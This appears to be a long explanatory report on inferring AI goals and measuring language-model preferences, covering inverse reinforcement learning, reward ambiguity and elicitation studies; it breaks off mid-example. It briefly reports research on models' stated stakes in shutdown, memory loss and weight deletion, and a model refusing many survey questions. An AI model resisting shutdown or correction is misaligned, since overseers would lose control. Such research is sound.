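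Goals are also harder to infer when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal has no distinctive internal signature, because many different arrangements of parameters can produce the same behaviour. But the test was narrow, because the networks were linear and the classifiers were given only the networks' parameters,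 not their activity while running.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers are open about the framework's assumptions. An assessor can do so by reporting which candidate goals they compared and at what level of detail.

### Looking inside a language model agent

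In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

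The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. We would expect this if the model was pursuing the goal square rather than following a habit such as moving right.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than without a key on the grid (71% against 76%).

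Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" is therefore an incomplete description of what guides the model. An assessor who had seen only grids with locked doors could not have discovered this, because in those grids fetching the key was always the right thing to do.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers called probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two steps from their true positions. On average, about 58% of the model's moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one.

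The assistant that booked the wrong flight because it misread a date made the same kind of mistake, and in this study researchers could measure it. But the reconstructed maps may not be what the model acts on. Overall, the model's moves fitted these maps somewhat less well than they fitted the real grids. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once. The study also covers only one model in a very simple world.

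### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A common version has four steps:

1. Record the system's choices and the options it had.
2. Assume a model of how the system chooses. In a standard one, the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

   P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b))

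V(a) is the total reward the system can expect if it chooses option a, and the sum covers every available option b. β measures how reliably the system picks better options. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best.
3. Assign each candidate reward function a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before looking at the choices.
4. Multiply each prior by the probability of the recorded choices under that reward function, then rescale the results to add up to 1 to get the posterior probabilities.

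Suppose the coding assistant has spare time and can either repair a program or document one. The assessor considers three reward functions, thinks them equally likely and takes β to be 1.1. The assistant repairs a program, repairs another, documents one and then repairs a third.

| Candidate | Value of repairing | Value of documenting | Chance of repairing | Probability of the four choices | Posterior |
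|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prefers repairing** | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.105 | 59% |
| **Prefers documenting** | 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.25³ × 0.75 = 0.012 | 6% |
| **All-zero reward** | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5⁴ = 0.063 | 35% |

The assistant probably prefers repairing, but there is about a one-in-three chance that it has no preference. If it made four more choices in the same proportion, the probability that it prefers repairing would rise to 73%.

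The formula uses only the product of β and the difference in value. If β were 0.55 and repairing were worth 2, the chance of repairing would still be 75%. An assessor therefore can't tell from the record whether the assistant has a strong preference that it pursues unreliably or a weak one that it pursues reliably. To compare the strength of two versions' preferences, the assessor has to assume something about how reliably each version pursues them.

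*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. An assistant that always made the better choice would reveal only the order of its options, while one that errs more often when options are close in value also reveals how far apart they are. This works only if its errors follow the formula and the assessor knows β.

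### Different rewards behind the same choices

More data doesn't always lead to a single answer. If the assessor assumes that the assistant always chooses optimally, no record of its behaviour can rule out a reward of zero for every outcome, because every choice is optimal under that reward. In the example above, repeated repairs count against the all-zero reward only because the assessor assumed that an indifferent assistant would choose at random.

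A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which turns a reward function R into another, R′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any function that assigns each state a number, as long as it assigns 0 to states where the task is over.

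Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 when the assistant has written tests but not yet repaired the program, and 0 otherwise. R′ then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for writing the tests and subtracts 5 when the assistant moves on to the repair. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the two amounts cancel. R′ therefore leads to the same choices as R, even though it appears to reward writing tests for its own sake.

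The numbers cancel in the same way along any sequence of states, except for the one attached to the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every sequence from a given start by the same amount. This never changes which behaviour is best, even in a new environment, so someone who only wants to reproduce good behaviour can ignore shaping.

Suppose Φ is 0 at the start of a day in research code and −10 at the start of a day in customer service. Then R′ adds 10 to every possible day in customer service and nothing to any day in research code, without changing what the assistant does in either job. An assessor who watched the assistant work in both jobs therefore couldn't tell which one it would rather have.

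Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons between whole histories rule out any shaping that treats the possible starting states differently. The assessor therefore needs to see the assistant choose between a day in one job and a day in the other. This is one reason to ask language models to compare outcomes directly.

### Goals and irrationality

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how well the system pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

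An assistant that reliably repairs programs could therefore be any of these:

| Goal | How the assistant chooses |
|---|---|
| Working programs | Competently |
| Broken programs | By picking the option that serves its goal worst |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | By repairing programs whatever its goal is |
| Performing exactly the actions it does perform | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |

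All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing the assistant in more environments cannot distinguish between them. But they differ on whether a world full of working programs would serve the assistant's goals.

The obvious reply is that the last three explanations are contrived and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that simplicity doesn't help:

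1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can generate the behaviour with one short extra instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, another short instruction creates a planner that ignores its reward function and always behaves that way. Adding the all-zero reward gives an explanation that is about as simple as any explanation can be.
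3. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs. The assistant that wants broken programs and always fails is therefore about as simple an explanation as the one that wants working programs and succeeds.

The argument assumes a programming language that can express these instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the extent of each bias.

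They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

With an AI system, the developer can also use what it knows about training. If the developer rewarded the assistant for writing working programs, it would be strange for the assistant to want broken ones and fail every time it tried to write one. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about how training affects goals, which the assistant's behaviour can't confirm. It is also little help with preferences that nobody trained for, such as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys.

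### False beliefs and temptation

We can allow a few specific kinds of irrationality, rather than every kind, and infer them together with the goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them.

Their agents divide the value of a future outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth 110/2 = $55 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days (110/32 = $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (100/31 = $3.23). On day 30, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

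In one of their scenarios, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If we assume that people always act on their preferences apart from random slips, neither route is easy to explain.

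The assumption can also reverse the conclusion. In another example, an agent goes to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This is only slightly better than even, so the main benefit is that the model doesn't treat giving in to temptation as proof of preference.

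False beliefs can also explain behaviour. Beth may have taken the long route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. If the coding assistant keeps using a library that no longer works, it may prefer that library or believe that it still works. An assessor could tell the assistant about the problem and see whether it switches.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two routes. The raters scored temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, which matches the model's inferences. This supports using the model for people, whose weaknesses the raters knew from everyday life. There is less reason to expect a language model's errors to take the same form as people's.

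According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of how people choose are known to be wrong in most applications. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt (2018) explains why a wrong model isn't safe to rely on even if it predicts accurately. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but a shop's sales data doesn't record the temperature. A model fitted to the data might attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or it might treat the changing choices as noise, as if people cared little which drink they got. Either version could predict sales well and still be wrong about what customers want, and its predictions could fail when conditions changed.

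As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred utility function by how well it predicts behaviour across many different situations, including deliberately altered ones. An assessor could infer the assistant's goals from its work in one job and test whether they predict its choices in another.

### Carrying an inferred reward into a new environment

Some ambiguities do no harm as long as the environment works as it did when the assessor observed the system, but become important when it changes. Suppose the assistant can patch a slow, messy program or leave it alone. A patch makes the program either fast or readable, with equal probability. Leaving it alone is worth 3. Two reward functions then agree about everything the assessor sees:

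| | Fast program | Readable program | Patching, at 50% fast | Patching, at 90% fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward A** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| **Reward B** | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Patching is worth 5 on average under both rewards, so the assistant patches equally often with either. Now suppose a new compiler, the tool that turns code into a running program, raises the chance of a fast program to 90%. Patching is then worth 9 under reward A, so the assistant should patch, but only 1 under reward B, so it should leave the program alone. The assessor could not have predicted which of these to expect from any amount of data from the old environment.

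Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. Suppose an assessor knows only the average reward of each action in the old environment. If the probabilities of an action's possible results change even slightly in the new environment, the action's average reward there could be any number, given what the assessor knows. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, which is natural for a goal that ranks outcomes.

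However, small changes cause trouble only if the rewards are extreme. If the chance of a fast program rose from 50% to just 51%, the verdict could reverse under a reward function that assigns −100 to fast programs and 110 to readable ones. Patching would be worth 5 before the change and 2.9 after it, just below the 3 for leaving the program alone. An assessor who has good reason to think such extreme values unlikely can rely on the inferred reward when the change is small.

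Observing the system in more than one environment helps with larger changes. In the example, an assessor who knows β and the value of leaving the program alone can work out the value of patching from how often the assistant patches. Let f be the reward for a fast program and r the reward for a readable one. At 50%, the assessor finds that 0.5f + 0.5r = 5. If the assessor also finds from the assistant's choices at 90% that 0.9f + 0.1r = 9, then f = 10 and r = 0, so the assistant has reward A.

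*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives general conditions under which an inferred reward transfers to a new environment. Observing two experts that share a reward function can be enough for transfer to any environment with the same states and actions, if the experts' environments work in sufficiently different ways. Observing one expert can be enough if the new environment differs only slightly from the expert's.

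Both experts must have the same reward function, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer retrained the assistant before moving it to the second environment, and the retraining replaced reward A with reward B. The choices at 90% would then give 0.9f + 0.1r = 1. Combining this with the earlier equation gives f = 0 and r = 10, and the assessor would wrongly conclude that the assistant had reward B all along. To avoid this, the assessor can run copies of the same version in both environments and prevent them from learning in either.

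## Measuring the preferences of language models

The coding assistant's work record can't show whether it would rather spend a day working on research code or in customer service. But the assistant is a language model, so an assessor can describe the two days and ask it to choose, as often as necessary. Several research groups have measured models' preferences with questions like this. The groups disagree about how coherent the preferences are, and the models' answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

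### Weights, conversations and characters

Before asking any questions, an assessor has to decide what "the assistant" refers to. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, the instance and the persona in *Studying AI Welfare Empirically*. Hung (2026) cites this distinction in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* and warns that a test may fail to separate the three.

The model consists of the trained weights, the parameters that all its conversations share. Its preferences are tendencies across conversations, such as choosing research code in 80 out of 100 new conversations. An instance is a single running conversation, and everything said in it so far can affect the next answer. After three hours of abuse from customers, an instance might choose research code every time, although the weights haven't changed. A persona is the character that answers. If the developer's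 prompt describes a cheerful helper called Sam who loves talking to customers, Sam may choose customer service.

Closing a conversation with a language model ends that instance but leaves the weights intact, while deleting the weights rules out any further conversation. A model's answer to "Would you mind being shut down?" is hard to interpret unless the question specifies what would be shut down.

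The attitude table also depends on whether its rows describe characters or the weights. Suppose the developer moves the assistant to customer service just by giving it Sam's prompt. This changes the preferences if the rows describe characters. If they describe the weights, the disposition to favour different work under different prompts stays the same, and that disposition is closer to a conditional goal.

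*Many Are My Names* (2026) examined features of a model's internal activity and found that characters the model role-plays keep many of the features associated with its default Assistant character, while characters in stories it writes do not. The paper leaves open whether a role-played character is an altered Assistant or a distinct speaker, and whether preferences carry over from one to the other. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi writes of Anthropic's interviews with its models that a model's account of its own welfare depends heavily on the circumstances of the discussion. The character that appears in such an interview may be only one of many.

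Attributing preferences to "the weights" requires care, because models built from the same base weights may have different preferences. Hung compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3, which another developer built from the same base weights using different later training. The two models' scores for 15 outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, while Llama's correlation with the unrelated DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.60. This suggests that later training shapes preferences more than the base weights do. However, Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of the questions, so its scores may be mostly noise.

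Most of the experiments below question a model's default character in fresh conversations. For a deployment decision, it is better to measure the preferences of the trained weights together with the developer's actual prompt, sampled over many conversations.

### From forced choices to scores

In the standard procedure, researchers show a model two options and require it to pick one. They repeat this with many pairs and then find the set of scores, one per option, that best predicts the choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of picking option i over option j depends on their scores, sᵢ and sⱼ:

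P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

This is the two-option version of the choice formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, so only the differences between scores matter. Each difference again combines how strong the preference is with how reliably the model chooses.

Wang and colleagues report scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A gap of D points gives:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

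If research code scored 600 points above customer service, the assistant would choose research code about 97 times in 100, since 1/(1 + 10^(−1.5)) is about 0.97. If the assistant chose research code only 75 times in 100, the gap would be about 191 points.

The predictions from a set of scores can also be wrong. Suppose research code is 200 points above writing documentation, which is 200 points above customer service. The assistant should choose the higher option 76% of the time in each pair, and research code over customer service 91% of the time. If it usually chose customer service over research code instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of scores could fit all three results. Researchers use the frequency of cycles as a measure of incoherence.

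Many models also favour an option because of its position or label. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. On these prompts, a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choices followed the position of the options, although the near-even split looks like indifference. Only frontier models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that met the deadline in 95–100% of cases. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B's preference stayed the same when the researchers swapped the options, so a model can pass a consistency check on one version of a question and fail on another.

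Researchers can correct for position by asking each question in both orders. Suppose a model chooses between research code and customer service, and the log odds of picking label A over label B are 3 when A is research code and −1 when A is customer service. Half the difference, (3 − (−1))/2 = 2, measures the preference for research code. Half the sum, (3 + (−1))/2 = 1, measures the bias toward label A. The correction assumes that this bias is equally strong in both orders.

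### Whether the choices fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used forced choices to study stated preferences. They described two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked the model which it preferred. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The answers had no consequences for the models, so the experiment shows consistency only in what models say they prefer.

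Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested consistency in more detail in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and required a one-letter answer. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next piece of text and converts these numbers into probabilities. At the standard setting, the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" is exactly the Bradley–Terry gap. In models with public weights, researchers can read this gap directly without repeating the question.

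This is convenient, but it doesn't show that the model has a preference. Any language model produces such a gap for any two labels, because of how it generates text. To find out whether there is a stable preference, researchers have to check whether the gaps from different questions fit together. Buchanan and Foster used six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Condition | What the model must do to pass | Scores of the twelve models |
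|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| **Reflexivity** | Treat two identical portfolios equally | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| **Monotonicity** | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 |
| **Transitivity** | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| **Continuity** | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
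| **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently once Buchanan and Foster had corrected for position, but the strength of their preferences was much less stable. On the last condition, a score of 0.5 for a single comparison means that adding a useless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. (This condition differs from the independence condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns gambles.) Several models also gave nearly all the probability to one of two identical portfolios. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide the choice when two options are close.

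A model can pass the completeness test without ranking the options, because it only has to reply "A" or "B". An assessor therefore can't use forced choices to tell whether a model has no preference between two jobs, a weak preference, or an equal liking for both. The assessor could offer "no preference" as a third answer, but a model might choose it because its training discourages claims about preferences.

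All twelve models were averse to risk, but by different amounts. Buchanan and Foster's formula scores a portfolio by its expected return μ minus a penalty for risk:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion, which ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Given a cautious portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one with 12% and 35%, the least risk-averse model would score them at about 4.6 and 7.8 and choose the bold one. The most risk-averse would score them at about 3.6 and −3.6 and choose the cautious one. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model towards chosen values of β, and its later choices matched the targets closely, so a developer can evidently change at least this kind of preference.

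The study covers one kind of choice, which the models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, made without reasoning first. Financial advice is also common in training data, so orderly choices between portfolios don't guarantee orderly choices between jobs.

Models' choices about their own situation have been much less coherent. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play for points in a game where earning the maximum brought a penalty such as shutdown. Hung reports that they found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested, and none at all in 54.2%.

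This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a model could rank outcomes without cycles and still fail to give up points in a regular way as the penalty rises. The studies also used different models and outcomes, so nobody can tell which difference explains the results. Hung gave Mikaelson and colleagues' prompts to a wider set of models, which might have helped, but did not finish analyzing the answers.

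### Choices the model has to carry out

People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another when they have to live with the result. Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models from ten providers name their choice of task on the first line of the response and then perform it. They argue that these choices are revealed preferences because each one determines what the model does next.

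Their first experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. Three of the six tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and converting Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same length of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, a difference that a simple preference for short answers would not produce. The difference grew with capability among models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83). Among models that never do, the trend was weaker and not statistically significant.

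The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. Of these, 180 came from the question-and-answer website Quora. The other 20 made up a "leisure" category, which the researchers created by letting models write freely and then working out questions that would prompt similar writing. Each model chose one question to answer from each of 900 pairs. Nearly every model preferred the leisure category to all others, and all 20 models tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgements. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 Elo points.

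Wang and colleagues also estimated how features of a question affected its score. The score fell by about 310 points if an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking. At that difference, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. Models also avoided obscene questions and favoured those with a distressed tone. A complaints desk would receive many questions with each of these features, so it isn't obvious whether the coding assistant would find the work appealing overall.

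In the third experiment, models chose between occupational tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, and those from real estate ranked lowest. The researchers stopped each response after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models did not know this when they chose.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences. On the Quora questions, more capable models also had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Leaving out models with a strong position bias weakened this to −0.60. For the occupational tasks, leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes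 it. That is reasonable for judging how coherently a model acts, but an assessor who wants to know what the model values should remove the position bias first.

The design has an advantage over hypothetical questions, but it doesn't settle why a model chooses as it does. Language models labelled the questions and agreed only moderately, and an apparent preference for "leisure" might be a preference for some other feature those questions share. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried using models' preferences as rewards for better work and found no reliable effect. People usually work harder for something they want. If a model doesn't, its choices may still follow a stable pattern, but an assessor shouldn't assume that the pattern will guide its other behaviour.

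Other work compares what models say with what they do. According to *new experimental paper on llm welfare*, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* compared models' verbal reports with how they moved around a virtual environment and selected topics of conversation, under varying costs and rewards. It found that stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated across conditions. Hung describes the same study as showing that the two can disagree. Both descriptions can be right, since a correlation allows exceptions. Wang and colleagues cite Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett* proposes new research on open questions that include when and why what models say and what they do diverge.

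### When the way of asking changes the answer

Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format of the question used to elicit preferences. The study is an independent, single-author report from a research sprint in August 2026, so it deserves some caution. But no earlier study had isolated the effect of question format in this way.

Eight models considered 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing their memory between conversations and being free to leave a distressing interaction. Hung put each outcome to each model five times with each of five instruments:

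- A forced choice between two described states.
- A "ramp" on which the model collects points at a rising cost, with numbers describing the cost. The score is the level at which the model stops.
- The same kind of ramp, with words describing the cost.
- A direct question about how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another.
- A request to predict which of two options the model is about to choose.

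Forced choice and self-prediction ranked outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. But forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung notes that an error in the wording of the verbal ramp could explain the negative correlation. Even without that result, there is no sign that a ramp and a forced choice measure the same preference. One possible reason is that a ramp partly measures how strictly a model follows the instruction to collect points.

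Hung separated the variation in the scores into parts. Differences between models that stayed the same under every instrument had a variance of 0.0279, while differences that depended on the particular combination of model, instrument and outcome had a variance of 0.1963. The second variance is 87.6% of the sum of the two, so most of what distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the instrument.

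The 87.6% comes from only five of the eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The calculation needs a score in every cell, so it leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, Llama and Hermes, which had gaps. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Imprecise estimates account for some of the 87.6%, since simulated data with no instrument effect gave an average of 27.8%. However, none of the 200 simulations exceeded 44.2%, and removing any one model or instrument from the real data left the figure between 78% and 93%.

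It would be wrong to conclude that 87.6% of a model's preferences are an illusion. The figure concerns only the differences between models. If all five disliked shutdown equally under every instrument, that would be a stable preference, but it wouldn't enter the calculation. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that models largely share their preferences among types of question. An assessor of the coding assistant wants to know how it ranks two jobs, whether or not other models agree, so the shared part should count too. Hung's variances make it possible to add it:

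| Part of the ranking | Same under every instrument | Changes with the instrument | Share that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared by all models** | 0.1883 | 0.3124 | 62% |
| **Specific to one model** | 0.0279 | 0.1963 | 88% |
| **One model's whole ranking** | 0.2162 | 0.5087 | 70% |

About 70% of the variation in a single model's whole ranking therefore changes with the instrument. This is less dramatic than Hung's headline result, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on one format.

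More instruments help much more than more repetitions. The reliability of a ranking based on n instruments, each used five times, is:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + changing variance/n + 0.3279/(5n))

The last term represents random variation between repetitions. Hung's five instruments give a reliability of 0.35 for the differences between models. Doubling the repetitions would raise this only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common requirement for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. The same formula gives about 11 instruments when it uses the variances for one model's whole ranking. Both numbers are rough, and they assume that any new instruments are as varied as Hung's, so ten rewordings of a forced choice would not be enough.

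Reliability also varied between outcomes. Differences in models' attitudes to human oversight were fairly stable across the five instruments, with a reliability of 0.89. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of memory between conversations, Hung could not distinguish any differences between models from noise. This doesn't show that models are indifferent to these outcomes.

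None of the five instruments required a model to carry out its choice. Hung planned a behavioural task but did not build it, so the study can't show whether preferences like those Wang and colleagues measured would also change with the format.

A model's measured preferences depend on the setting as well as the question. Hung reports that Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied a model's deployment context in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* and found that its exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. Suppose the coding assistant treats an hour of research code as worth two hours of customer service. After a change of that size, the hour could be worth 4.9 hours of customer service, or only 0.8, in which case the assistant would prefer an hour of customer service to an hour of research code.

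The contrast also appears when models choose what to do. Wang and colleagues asked the 20 models to write about anything they wanted, and 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they gave the models web search and a computer, the models' interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Someone who saw only the essays would have thought the models much more alike than they were.

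### What an assessor can call an actual preference

If the assistant picks research code in 75% of forced choices, the assessor can report only that result, along with the prompt and the format. To say that the assistant prefers research code, the assessor needs evidence that the result doesn't depend on those details. At a minimum, the assistant should still favor research code when the assessor swaps the order of the options, rewords the descriptions or adds an irrelevant third job. It should also favor research code in different kinds of tests, including at least one where it has to do the work it chooses.

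Comparing two jobs takes fewer instruments than reliably ranking 15 outcomes, but a few may not be enough. If four instruments each favoured one job at random, all four would still agree one time in eight. With six, the chance falls to one in 32. Six seems a sensible minimum for an important decision, provided they are really different. For example, the assessor could let the assistant pick tickets from a mixed queue, or measure how much computing time it would give up to avoid a transfer. Forced choice and self-prediction should count as one instrument, since they gave nearly identical results.

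Changing the context can change whose preferences the assessor is measuring. To fill in the top row of the attitude table, the assessor should ask about both jobs under the research prompt, in several of the conversations and projects that the assistant normally handles. Answers given under a customer-service prompt don't belong in the top row because they are evidence about a different character's preferences, though they may give some indication of what retraining would do.

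The direction of a preference is easier to establish than its strength. Buchanan and Foster found that preference orderings were stable but intensities were not, and exchange rates shift with the context. The fixed-actual rule often needs only the direction, since 6 against 2 gives the same verdict as 6 against 5. But when an outcome is uncertain, such as which desk the assistant will get, it also needs the strength. The own-situation rule and Pettigrew's average always need strengths, measured on a common scale that none of these instruments provides.

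When different ways of measuring a preference disagree, the assessor should report that the preference is not established. Entering equal scores for the two jobs in the table would instead report that the assistant is indifferent between them. Suppose the assistant favours research code in forced choices but keeps picking customer complaints from a mixed queue. The assessor then has no good reason to enter any pair of scores, and averaging the two results would hide the conflict.

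## Predicting from observed situations to new ones

Suppose an assessor has established that the coding assistant wants working programs, and the scientists then move to a new kind of hardware. Nobody has retrained the assistant, so only the facts have changed. Even if the assessor knows the goal exactly, they could wrongly predict from the assistant's past behavior what it would choose on the new hardware, and its actual choice might not serve its goal.

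### What an observer can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much a system's behaviour in one environment reveals about its choices in another. They make three assumptions, all of which help the observer:

- The system acts as if it had a causal model of its world (a set of rules for how some things affect others), and it picks the option with the highest expected utility according to that model.
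- The model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each option in the environment where the observer watched the system.
- The observer has unlimited data on the results of every option, including the utility the system gets from them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In practice, an assessor has to infer the utilities, but here the observer can read them, so any remaining uncertainty comes from what the system believes.

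The observer can't see the causal model, so they have to consider every model that fits the record. In each one, the "preference gap" between two options is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second in the new situation. If the gap is positive in every model, the observer can rule out the system choosing the second option. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for a developer if the dangerous option is the one ruled out.

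### Two models that fit the same record

In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Level 1 | No | Yes |
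| **2** | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| **3** | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| **4** | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **5** | Level 0 | No | No |

Overall, 40% of patients recover on A and 60% on B, so the system prefers B. The developer now considers using it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce the table above but disagree about these patients:

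| | Recover on A | Recover on B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | Type 4 only (20%) | Everyone except type 2 (80%) | B |
| **Second model** | Everyone except type 1 (80%) | Types 1 and 4 (40%) | A |

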